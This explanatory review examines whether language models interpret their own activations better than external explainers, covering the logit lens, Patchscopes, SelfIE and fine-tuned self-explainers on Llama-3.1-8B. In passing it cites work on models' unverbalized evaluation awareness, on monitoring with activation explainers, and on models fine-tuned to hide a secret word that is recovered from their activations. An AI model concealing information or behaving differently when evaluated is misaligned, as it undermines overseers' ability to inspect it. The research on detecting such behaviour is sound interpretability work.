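# Whether a model can interpret its own architecture's activations better than an external decoder

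## What the question asks and what would answer it

A large language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between reading a prompt and producing the next word. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers encode. Since about 2024, some researchers have given activations to a language model and asked it to describe them in plain English. The model under study is the target, and the model that writes the description is the explainer, which papers also call a verbalizer, decoder or oracle.

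Most explainers start as a copy of the model they explain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that this usually works better than starting from a different model. But a copy shares the target's weights, architecture and activations, so this result doesn't show which of these matters. If only a copy can interpret a model well, each new model needs an explainer trained for it. Otherwise, one explainer could serve many models.

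### From tokens to activations

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a table. That vector is the token's embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that serves as the target in several of the main experiments, it has 4,096 entries. The embedding then passes through 32 layers. In each layer an attention module brings in material from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither module replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. Leaving out normalisation, Barez and colleagues write one layer as

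hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, and h′ₗ is the vector once attention has made its addition. This running vector is the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Every layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream, so an embedding and an activation from layer 20 have the same number of dimensions and occupy the same space. No operation in the stream favours a particular axis, so rotating the whole coordinate system and adjusting the weights to match would leave the computation unchanged. Meaning therefore attaches to directions in the space, and training, rather than the architecture, determines what each direction represents.

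Older tools for finding these directions don't use a second language model. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights fitted on labelled examples, and outputs a classification, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary D of directions, called SAE features, and approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them, h ≈ Dz, where nearly all entries of z are zero. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing h and the total size of the entries of z. One public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation. An automated pipeline then collects the texts on which each feature is most active and writes a label for the feature. For example, a feature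 active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be labelled "city names".

### Handing an activation over as if it were a word

The explainer is also a transformer, and its first layer receives a sequence of embedding vectors, which don't have to come from the lookup table. An experimenter can write a prompt such as "What does X mean at layer 12?", look up embeddings for every word except X, and put the target's activation in the place of X. The explainer then runs as usual and writes an answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert vectors this way in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the same step for a newer type of explainer, a complete copy of the target. Li, Guo and colleagues' explainers struggled with vectors from parts of the target other than the residual stream, and they suspect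 that a vector has to be inserted at the same kind of place it came from.

Some methods use the explainer without further training, while others fine-tune it on vectors with known descriptions to raise the probability it gives to the correct description. The target isn't trained, so a self-explainer (an explainer that starts as a copy of the target) is no longer quite the same model as the target after fine-tuning. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and use "self-explaining" in a looser sense.

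If the target's activation vectors differ in length from the explainer's, they need a projection, a learned matrix that maps them into the explainer's space. Llama-3.1-70B, whose vectors have 8,192 entries, needs one to explain its smaller relative, whose vectors have 4,096. An Activation Oracle, which is a copy of the target fine-tuned to answer free-form questions about activations, does not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the vector can be inserted directly because the dimensions match. But matching dimensions guarantee only that the vector fits. Li, Guo and colleagues still trained a projection for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, although its vectors also have 4,096 entries.

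### Four relations between explainer and target

A model's architecture is its design, including the number of layers, their width and the number of attention heads. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training sets. An explainer can share either, both or neither with its target.

| Relation to the target | Weights | Architecture | Example, for the target Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
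| Same weights | identical at the start | same | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Sibling | close, through shared training | same | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Same architecture, separate training | unrelated | same | a second model built to the same blueprint from new random weights |
| Different architecture | unrelated | different | Qwen3-8B |

According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor will probably receive a sibling, meaning a fine-tuned copy of a known model, and training a new explainer for each copy would cost more than the audit. Reusing an existing explainer seems feasible. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied explainers built for one model to lightly fine-tuned versions of it without retraining, and reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest model. *Universal Activation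 Verbalizer* (2026) works across model families, using a single Qwen3-4B decoder for Llama and Gemma targets.

The word "architecture" literally describes the row for separate training, which is nearly empty. Li, Guo and colleagues chose five explainers to differ as little as possible from the target in architecture, size or training, and none clearly belongs in that row. Llama-3-8B has exactly the target's architecture, but it is the previous release. Its training is very similar and its activations almost coincide with the target's, so in practice it is a sibling. Qwen3-8B has the same width and number of heads as the target but has 36 layers and a narrower MLP.

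What to expect from that row is also unsettled. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so two separately trained models with the same architecture could encode the same fact along quite different directions. But according to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", models trained on similar tasks converge towards a common internal form. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, in which models learn similar algorithms, and less for the strong version, in which the representations themselves converge.

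In discussions of this question, "its own architecture" usually means the same weights or a sibling model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critique of introspection claims, argues that a model's advantage in explaining itself "follows from the architecture", because it works in its own representational space while any other model needs an extra alignment step. The argument is plausible, but it concerns weights and activations rather than architecture, since a separately trained model with the same architecture would also need the alignment step. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses the term "family-matched" decoder and credits the decoder's success to a more compatible activation space. This description is closer to what the experiments vary.

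### Three claims under the name "privileged access"

Li, Guo and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They call this the Privileged Access Hypothesis and report that it generally holds. The difference in accuracy is the self-advantage, and measuring it requires one target model, two explainers trained on the same data, and a way to score their explanations.

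Philosophers mean something else by the term. A person knows that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from her face or her words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and turns it into a two-part test for language models. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who has only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, and the model can, because its internal states encode it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar definition from the philosopher William Alston (1971) and applies it to explainers. Information is privileged under this definition if it can be obtained by inspecting the target's activations but not by prompting the target. The definition therefore compares an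 explainer with the target's own text, and doesn't involve a second explainer.

A further claim is that a model can explain itself better than a rival with equivalent resources for training and inference. Belinda Li, who is also the lead author of the paper with Guo, sets this standard in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) and requires that the rival have the model's inputs and outputs. Without that condition, the model could run itself and describe the outputs, which a rival could do too.

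Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition, which requires introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, and she correctly reports a fever. Her report has a causal link to her internal state, which is all that the "lightweight" definition in Comşa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires. It fails the stricter definition because anyone at the bedside could have read the same thermometer.

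Under this stricter standard, a self-explainer counts as a process available to a third party, because an auditor who holds the target's weights can copy them and fine-tune the copy. Its lead over Qwen3-8B would show that copying the target is a good way to build an explainer, but not that the target has access to anything the auditor lacks.

The literature often merges these claims. Barez and colleagues define the privileged access hypothesis as a model's access to internal variables that behavioural analysis cannot reliably recover, "providing a comparative advantage" as an interpreter of itself. This definition combines privileged information with self-advantage, but the first does not necessarily lead to the second.

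Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues give an example that shows why. A target processes a sentence that mentions Alice, and the explainer has to name her country of origin, which the sentence leaves out. The target may have retrieved the country from its weights, so that the activation now encodes it. Or the activation may encode little more than the name, and the explainer supplies the country from its own weights. In the second case, a copy of the target picks out the name easily and stores the same facts about Alice, so it gives the answer the target would give. An unrelated explainer sometimes gets the name wrong, and may store no facts about Alice at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that the copy is right 80 times in 100 and the unrelated explainer 60 times, a self-advantage of 20 points. If the copy also scores 80 when given the sentence and no activation, then the activation has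 added nothing to the text, and anyone could have learned the country by prompting the target. The explanation therefore carries no privileged information, even though the self-advantage is real.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* calls this kind of shortcut text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to reading activations in natural language. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes a related point, that its own explainer starts from the same base model as the target and so shares its priors. The experiments do not separate the two.

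Privileged information can also appear where nobody has shown a self-advantage. Researchers have fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences* recovered the word from the activations of most such models. The word is not in the prompt, although it may be possible to guess it from the hints a model writes. This result does not show whether an unrelated explainer would have found the word in the same vectors.

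### The crossed design

Suppose model B describes its own activations better than model A does. B may have an advantage in explaining its own activations, or it may be better at explaining activations in general, perhaps because it is larger or follows instructions more closely. Testing both models only on B's activations cannot distinguish these explanations. In a crossed design, each model explains both models' activations. The scores below are invented.

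| | No self-advantage: target A | No self-advantage: target B | Self-advantage: target A | Self-advantage: target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 50 | 55 | 65 | 55 |
| Explainer B | 60 | 65 | 60 | 80 |

In the case without a self-advantage, a researcher who tested only target B would find B ahead by 10 points and might well announce one. Target A corrects the mistake, since B is ahead by 10 points there too. In the other case each model wins on its own activations, A by 5 points and B by 25, and no difference in general skill could produce that pattern. If s(A,B) stands for the score of explainer A on target B, the estimate is

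self-advantage = ½ [ s(A,A) − s(B,A) + s(B,B) − s(A,B) ]

General skill cancels because it enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The difficulty of each target also cancels, because every subtraction compares two explainers on the same target. The invented scores give 0 in one case and 15 in the other. The calculation assumes that skill, difficulty and self-advantage add together, which becomes doubtful near the top of the scale.

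Comparing one explainer across two targets is less reliable. A might score 65 on itself and 55 on B only because A's activations are easier to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), which trains models to explain their own behaviour, had to rule out this possibility for successive versions of one model. A later version explained its predecessor with 78.5% accuracy, the same accuracy the predecessor had reached on the original model, so the predecessor had not become easier to explain.

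Li, Guo and colleagues crossed Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B in this way for two of their tasks. Such a pair can show that a self-advantage exists but not what causes it, because the two models differ in weights, architecture and activations together. To isolate architecture, one would train two models with the same architecture from different random initializations, cross them, and add an explainer with a different architecture and comparable general skill. If the explainer that shared only the target's architecture did better than the one with a different architecture after equal training, architecture would explain some of the advantage. If both trailed a copy of the target by the same margin, the advantage would come from shared weights or the similar activations that come with them.

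### What the self-explainer has to beat

Testing the hypothesis of Li, Guo and colleagues requires another language model given the same training on the same target. Some studies of introspection do not include one. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) says that its results neither support nor refute privileged access in models without fine-tuning, and that training a different explainer would test for it.

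A probe takes much less compute than a self-explainer, but it answers only the question it was fitted to. If it matches the self-explainer on that question, the language model has added convenience but no accuracy. A sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting correlated features or noise, so the standard check is to fit the same probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. This problem is a greater concern for an explainer with billions of weights and a store of facts, because it is far more flexible than any probe.

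SAE labels are an unusual baseline because they often also serve as the ground truth. Li, Guo and colleagues train their explainers on such labels, and no method can outscore the labels on a measure of agreement with them. To compare the explainers with the labels, they use another language model to predict from a description where the feature should be active, then correlate the prediction with the feature's real activity. They also include a simple lookup, which finds the most similar feature in the training set and returns its label. An explainer that does no better than the lookup may only have memorised its training data.

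Comparison with these rivals doesn't test for privileged information, because they all have the activation or a description derived from activations. Testing for it requires a text-only baseline, a model that gets the same question and the target's input text but no activation. The most demanding baseline is a copy of the target, because it stores the same facts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran that baseline on a set of factual questions that earlier papers had used to show that explainers work. On average, the copy without activations did at least as well as the explainers that had them.

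## Reading a model's activations with an untrained copy of it

The first models used to explain their own activations were not trained to do so. Researchers took a vector out of a model, put it back into the same model at another place, and read the text the model then generated. This works to some extent because a transformer's layers tend to store information in the same form, as a 2020 blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2 showed.

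### The logit lens

The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and its residual stream carries a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied the same multiplication to vectors from earlier layers, a technique that became known as the logit lens. From the middle of the network onward, the top-scoring tokens were often close to the model's final answer. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and, in later layers, the correct "oregressive".

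This is possible because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final matrix can pick up anything an early layer added that no later layer cancelled.

The architecture alone doesn't guarantee that the final matrix can decode earlier vectors. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could start by rotating the vector it receives without changing the model's predictions, but the final matrix would then turn any earlier vector into nonsense. Training discourages such rotations. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the vector as it is takes very little learning. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

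However, the layers' representations match only approximately, so a vector sometimes needs translating even within one model. GPT-2's first layer changes the vector so abruptly that, through the logit lens, the result already looks more like the final output than like the input token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other open models, and that the representation of a feature can drift from layer to layer. The paper's "tuned lens" corrects this drift with a learned affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each layer.

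### From single tokens to sentences

The logit lens returns only tokens. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, and Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, worked out at about the same time how to get whole sentences. Like the trained explainers that came later, both methods put a saved vector h in the place of a placeholder, such as "x", in a second prompt. The researcher also chooses the layer at which h replaces the placeholder's own vector:

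h_placeholder ← f(h)

If the explainer is an exact copy of the target, f can leave h unchanged. The logit lens is the special case in which h goes straight to the last layer.

In one example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues give Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, the text "Diana, Princess of Wales" and save the vector from the last token of the name. The second prompt gives three short definitions, including "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with a bare "x". They insert the saved vector at "x", in this case at the layer it came from, and Vicuna continues the pattern by defining whatever the vector represents.

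| Layer | Vicuna-13B's definition (shortened) |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles |

The second prompt doesn't contain the words "Diana" or "Princess", so attention must have carried the rest of the name into the last token's vector by layer 6. Her dates, like Alice's country, may have come from the explainer's weights rather than the vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the vector is inserted can add information.

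Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of a description comes from the vector. They subtract each token's probability without the vector from its probability with the vector, keeping the preceding words the same. In "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the name should score high, and the rest should score low if the model would have continued that way anyway. The score identifies text that merely follows from earlier text, but it can't identify a fact that the explainer retrieves from its own weights while processing the vector, because removing the vector removes that fact too.

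### What the first tests found

The simplest test was to recover the model's final next-token prediction from an intermediate vector. Patchscopes, using a prompt of repeated tokens, did this better than the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 upward in all four models Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried. Some of this advantage comes from extra computation, because the inserted vector passes through the explainer's remaining layers, which the lenses skip.

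In a harder test, on facts, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took GPT-J's vector for a subject, such as "United States", and put it in place of x in a prompt to the untrained copy, such as "The largest city in x". They compared the copy's answers with those of a linear probe on 12 kinds of factual and commonsense relation. The copy was significantly more accurate on six relations, and the probe was significantly more accurate on one. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, the copy scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%.

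The test conditions favoured the copy. A probe can only choose among answers from its training data, so it cannot name an executive absent from that data, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. The copy's answer counted as correct if the right name appeared within 20 tokens for any insertion layer. The test also included only facts that GPT-J could state when prompted in words, so none of the answers was privileged information.

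Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on Llama-2-70B-Chat with passages from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each passage describes a series of actions and the state of various objects. They inserted the vector from the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between two possible states. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, scoring higher on vectors from later layers. This roughly matched a linear probe fitted to 100 examples. Random guessing would be right half the time, so 60% is a weak result.

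The 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 did worse than the 70B version, mostly because they more often ignored the instruction to choose. They did so in 27% and 18% of their answers, respectively, compared with 4% for the 70B version. When they followed the instruction, all three were similarly accurate. A model explaining its own activations can therefore score badly because it follows prompts poorly, even when it can read the vector. An unrelated model that follows prompts better might partly make up for being less familiar with the vector.

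### Scale, layer and wording

The length of the inserted vector strongly affects the explanation. An SAE feature is only a direction, so the experimenter has to choose a length. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) multiplied feature directions from Google's Gemma 2B by a range of scales and inserted them at "X" in the prompt "What is the meaning of the word X?". The model gave explanations that contradicted one another at low scales, and at high scales it gave empty ones such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best scale varied between features.

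The wrong answers are also fluent, so a reader can't spot them from the wording. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a feature of a Llama model that is active on code for handling events, such as a mouse click. At scale 1 the untrained model described "a small hill or mound of earth", at scale 2 an alarm, and at scale 3 a formal meeting. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example for effect, but most vectors do work only within a narrow range of scales.

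Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a way to choose the scale automatically. They first measured how closely the layer 16 vector for the prompt's last token points in the direction of the feature. A high value means the feature has reached the place where the answer begins, but the value keeps rising after the explanations have become generic. The second measure was entropy, which is low when the model is confident about the first word of its answer. Entropy often dips at the best scale, but it can be even lower at scales that are far too small. A weighted combination of the two measures placed the best scale among its top three candidates much more often than either measure alone.

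A Llama 70B judge found that the self-explanations agreed with existing labels for only about half of the features. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. Under their stricter criteria, only the self-explanation was correct in 20 cases and only the existing label in 21; under looser criteria, the figures were 33 and 9. The existing labels were a weak standard because GPT-3.5 wrote them after seeing only a few examples of each feature.

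The choice of insertion layer also causes problems. In the TextWorld test, accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues inserted the vector after about layer 20, possibly because too few layers remained to carry its content to the answer. Late insertion also leaves the placeholder's original vector in the earlier layers, where the words of the answer can still attend to it. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted Vicuna's vector for "Paris Hilton" at layer 6, the model described a socialite and television personality, but when they inserted it at layer 7, the model described a "placeholder for a variable or concept".

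The explanations also depend on the wording of the prompt. Asking for a meaning suits features that represent a meaning, but Gemma 2B also has a feature for words that begin with "Char". For this feature the model produced definitions such as "a give or gift", apparently by way of "charity". A prompt that asked it to repeat "X" four times recovered the spelling somewhat better. A reader of *Self-explaining SAE features* reported that explanations changed when "concept" or "number" replaced "word" in the prompt, and that at high scales they drifted towards letters of the alphabet because the placeholder was itself a letter.

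### What training changed

Patchscopes and SelfIE now serve mainly as baselines for trained explainers. Li, Guo and colleagues found that models can't always explain their features without training, but that a little fine-tuning makes them much better at it than untrained methods. Because fine-tuning changes the explainer, the improvement doesn't show what the untrained copy was missing.

Pepper and colleagues give a clearer answer, because they left the model frozen and trained only the function f that prepares the vector for insertion. Their simplest version is

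f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a vector that stays the same for every input. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this comes to 4,097 trainable numbers. They collected vectors for nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics by prompting the model with "Tell me about" and the topic, and then checked whether a description of the vector matched the right topic better than any other. The untrained copy succeeded for 1.3% of topics, even with the best of six scales. With the trained α and b it succeeded for 79.4%, and with a full matrix in place of α for 93.7%. The vectors had contained the topic all along, and the frozen model was able to name it, so the failure lay in how the vector was handed over.

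In a separate comparison on SAE features, b accounted for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the labels. Because b is the same for every feature, it can't carry information about any particular one. When Pepper and colleagues inserted b with no activation, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Much of the improvement therefore came from getting the model to give the right kind of answer.

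Larger models still needed this training. In Qwen-2.5 models from 7B to 72B, the right topic was among the 100 closest matches to an untrained copy's description less than 2% of the time.

Pepper and colleagues also looked for the unspoken middle step in questions such as where the author of *The Republic* was born, which the model answers with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Each question had 6,400 descriptions, ten for every combination of 32 layers and 20 token positions, and a method succeeded if at least one description named the middle step. The untrained copy succeeded on 56.4% of 500 such questions, and the trained version on 91.0%. Where both succeeded, the middle step appeared in 0.38% of the untrained descriptions and 4.26% of the trained ones. Someone who didn't already know the middle step would have had little chance of spotting it among the untrained descriptions.

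### Which models can do without a map

A model can probably take in another model's vectors unchanged only if the two have the same or very similar weights. Versions of the same model seem to be similar enough. Pepper and colleagues gave SAE features from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the Instruct version, without any map between the two. They scored each description by generating short texts from it and counting how many activated the feature. Descriptions from the untrained model scored 30.1%, not far below the 36.6% for the standard labels.

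The rotation argument predicts that a vector copied unchanged into a separately trained model with the same architecture would mean little or nothing there. Neither *Patchscopes* nor *SelfIE* tested this. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved vectors from Vicuna-7B to Vicuna-13B, and from a smaller to a larger Pythia model, using learned affine maps between the layers even though the models in each pair came from the same family. They left other families to future work.

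A copy is therefore more convenient, because it needs no map and no data to fit one. The Vicuna results are no evidence that it is also more accurate. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had the 7B and 13B models describe 400 people, places and other entities, half well known and half obscure, from the 7B model's vectors. The 13B model's descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the 7B model's own. With Pythia, where the smaller model was better at the task to begin with, switching to the larger one helped less. General skill could explain both results, and when descriptions are compared with Wikipedia, an explainer's score depends on what it knows about an entity as well as on whether it identifies it. The experiment also didn't test the reverse, with the 7B model describing the 13B model's vectors.

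## Which explainer describes Llama-3.1-8B's features best

Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned several explainers on the same labelled SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on vectors that were not in the training data. Unlike the studies of untrained copies, theirs compared a copy of the target with a model from another family. The comparison most relevant to self-advantage is between a copy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of about the same size. The copy was more accurate on every test, by about 5 to nearly 30 points depending on the kind of vector.

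### What the explainers learned to predict

Each training example pairs a feature with a short English label. The features come from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the target model. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and automated descriptions of them. For one feature from layer 15, the label is "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote this label from a list of tokens and the feature's activation on each.

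A label of this kind describes the text on which a feature is active and leaves out the feature's effect on the target's next word. The explainer receives only the direction v and the layer number ℓ, without any of that text, and must generate a description of the kind of text that would activate the feature.

The explainer receives v in the place of a word's embedding, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer with the label y by minimising

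loss = − average over (v, ℓ) of log p(y | Πℓ v, ℓ)

Here p is the probability the explainer assigns to the label, given the inserted vector and the layer number. The loss is zero when every label has a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities fall.

Πℓ is the projection, with a separate matrix for each layer of the target. The self-explainer receives v unchanged, without a projection. For Qwen3-8B, Li, Guo and colleagues started the matrices at random values and trained them along with the model's own weights. Each matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and the training data covered 31 layers (Neuronpedia had no features for layer 3), so Qwen3-8B's training had to learn about 520 million additional values from scratch.

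The layer number in the prompt had little effect on the descriptions. When Li, Guo and colleagues removed it from 100 test prompts or replaced it with a wrong one, about three quarters of the first ten tokens of each description stayed the same.

### How the descriptions were scored

GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model, compared each description with Neuronpedia's label for 1,550 held-out features, 50 from each layer. It rated each description from 1 to 5, and these ratings were converted to scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. In the examples from its instructions, a description that mentions jazz musicians and concerts gets a 4 if the label is "references to music", and a description that mentions dogs and cats gets a 2 if the label is about farm animals. The instructions also call for a 5 in borderline cases between 4 and 5, which makes the scale somewhat lenient.

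To check the judge, one person compared 100 pairs of descriptions, picking the better one or calling a tie. The judge's scores implied the same choice in 64 pairs and the opposite choice in only 3. The paper reports 81.25% agreement, which includes partial credit for near misses, such as a pair that the person called a tie and the judge scored 100 and 75. The judge is accurate enough to rank explainers over 1,550 features, but its scores for any single feature are unreliable.

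The labels are a bigger problem. Li, Guo and colleagues read 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero and blamed the explainer for only 27% of them. Most of the rest involved a poor label, a mistake by the judge, or a feature so rarely active that its meaning is hard to predict. In one case, the feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label was technical terms about computation, while the explainer's description, comparisons or contrasts, was correct. The 27% slightly understates the explainer's errors, because a wrong description of a rarely active feature is still wrong. It also covers only the worst scores, so it isn't the explainer's overall error rate.

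The simulator score doesn't use the held-out label at all. The simulator is a separate language model that reads a text and a description and predicts how active the described feature should be on each token. Transluce, the research lab where Li and several of her co-authors did this work, has published it. Given "we'll go visit NYC" and the description "city names", it might predict 0.1 for "visit" and 0.9 for "NYC". The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity:

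score(y) = average over texts x of corrₜ( ⟨hₜ(x), v⟩ , â(x, t, y) )

⟨hₜ(x), v⟩ is the dot product of v with the target's activation at token t, which measures how far that activation points along v. â(x, t, y) is the simulator's prediction. A correlation of 1, reported as 100, means the description predicts the pattern perfectly, and 0 means it predicts nothing. Correlation ignores scale, so a feature that reaches 12 on "NYC" and stays near zero elsewhere still matches the prediction of 0.9.

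Li, Guo and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia's labels, so it may work best with descriptions in the same style. That would favour the fine-tuned explainers over an untrained copy, but it wouldn't obviously favour Llama-3.1-8B over Qwen3-8B, because both learned the style from the same labels.

### From single features to whole activations

The explainers were trained only on SAE features, but Li, Guo and colleagues also tested them on two other kinds of vector. A full activation is the target's whole residual-stream vector at one token of ordinary web text, and it usually combines many features. An activation difference is one activation minus another, such as the activation for "Rome is the capital of" minus the one for "Paris is the capital of". Neither kind has labels, so only the simulator can score the descriptions. A description of a full activation scores well if it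 picks out the other tokens whose activations point in a similar direction.

| Explainer | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Full activations (simulator) | Activation differences (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Lookup, all layers | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
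| Lookup, same layer only | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia's labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Both lookups measure similarity with the dot product. The untrained copy uses the SelfIE method and is scored on the best of its five attempts.

On held-out features, the self-explainer scores 6 points higher than Qwen3-8B with the judge and 4.5 points higher with the simulator, a modest advantage. Qwen3-8B beats both lookups and the untrained copy, so a model that shares no training with Llama can learn to extract most of the information in these labels from Llama's feature directions.

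The self-explainer's descriptions also predict the features' activity slightly better than Neuronpedia's labels do. This is possible because the experiment used Neuronpedia's ready-made labels, which fall short of the paper's formal definition of a label as the description with the highest possible simulator score. An explainer that learns from many thousands of noisy labels can average out some of their mistakes.

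Pepper and colleagues found something similar by checking how often texts written from a description activate the feature. For Llama Scope features, texts written from descriptions by their best adapter trained on the Llama Scope labels activated the feature 46.1% of the time, compared with 36.6% for texts written from the labels. For 87 of 3,243 features, no text written from any wording of the label activated the feature, while all ten texts written from a self-explanation did.

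On full activations, the self-explainer's lead over Qwen3-8B grows from 4.5 points to nearly 29 on the same simulator score. Qwen3-8B scores far below both lookups and 22 points below the untrained copy. The untrained copy benefits from having five attempts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the lookups had only one attempt each. Qwen3-8B also comes last on activation differences.

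The self-explainer clearly does more than recall its training data when it describes single features, but its results on activation differences are less impressive. There it scores only 3.4 points higher than a lookup in a table of labelled features from the same layer, which scores 28.6.

### Why Qwen3-8B fails on full activations

One explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B's layers already process mixtures of its features on every token, so a copy may be able to interpret a mixture even though its fine-tuning included only single features. Qwen3-8B does not process Llama's vectors when it runs on text.

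The projection offers another explanation, and the experiment can't separate the two. An activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, and a projection is linear, so

Πh ≈ z₁Πd₁ + z₂Πd₂ + …

Qwen3-8B therefore receives a mixture of vectors like those it was trained on, plus any part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture. Training only required each Πd to be recognisable on its own, not to match how Qwen3-8B would represent the same concept. The projection could have become an arbitrary code, with a recognisable vector for each kind of label, and Qwen3-8B may be unable to decode such vectors once several are added together.

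Results from Pepper and colleagues support this worry. Their frozen explainer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was nearly identical to the model that the features came from. When they trained a full-matrix map, like Qwen3-8B's projection, its loss was 0.64 on the SAE features in the training data and 1.74 on held-out features. Pepper and colleagues compare this to learning a lookup table.

They also trained a full matrix on vectors for Wikipedia topics and tested it on Llama Scope features. Its descriptions succeeded 22.1% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the untrained copy and 39.3% for the simpler map αh + b trained on the same topics. So when the kind of vector changes after training, a flexible map can make even a model's descriptions of its own features worse than the untrained copy's. Qwen3-8B failed in the same way, although its vectors changed from features to activations and its own weights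 were trained too.

Some of the 29-point gap, perhaps most of it, may therefore come from a projection that fits only one kind of vector, so the gap does not reliably measure how much better a model understands itself. Li, Guo and colleagues' results with Llama-3.1-70B support this explanation, since the model's score on full activations depended heavily on how they initialised its projection. The smaller gap on held-out features is less exposed to this problem, because the projection was trained on that kind of vector.

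### Learning from fewer labels

Li, Guo and colleagues also trained the explainers on smaller samples of the data. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, the self-explainer reached 71% of its final judge score. Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own and the lookups 55% of theirs. Since the final scores differ, it helps to convert these percentages into points:

| Explainer | Judge score with 0.8% of the features (approximate) | Judge score with all features |
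|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 54 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 25 | 70.3 |
| Lookup, all layers | 32 | 58.5 |

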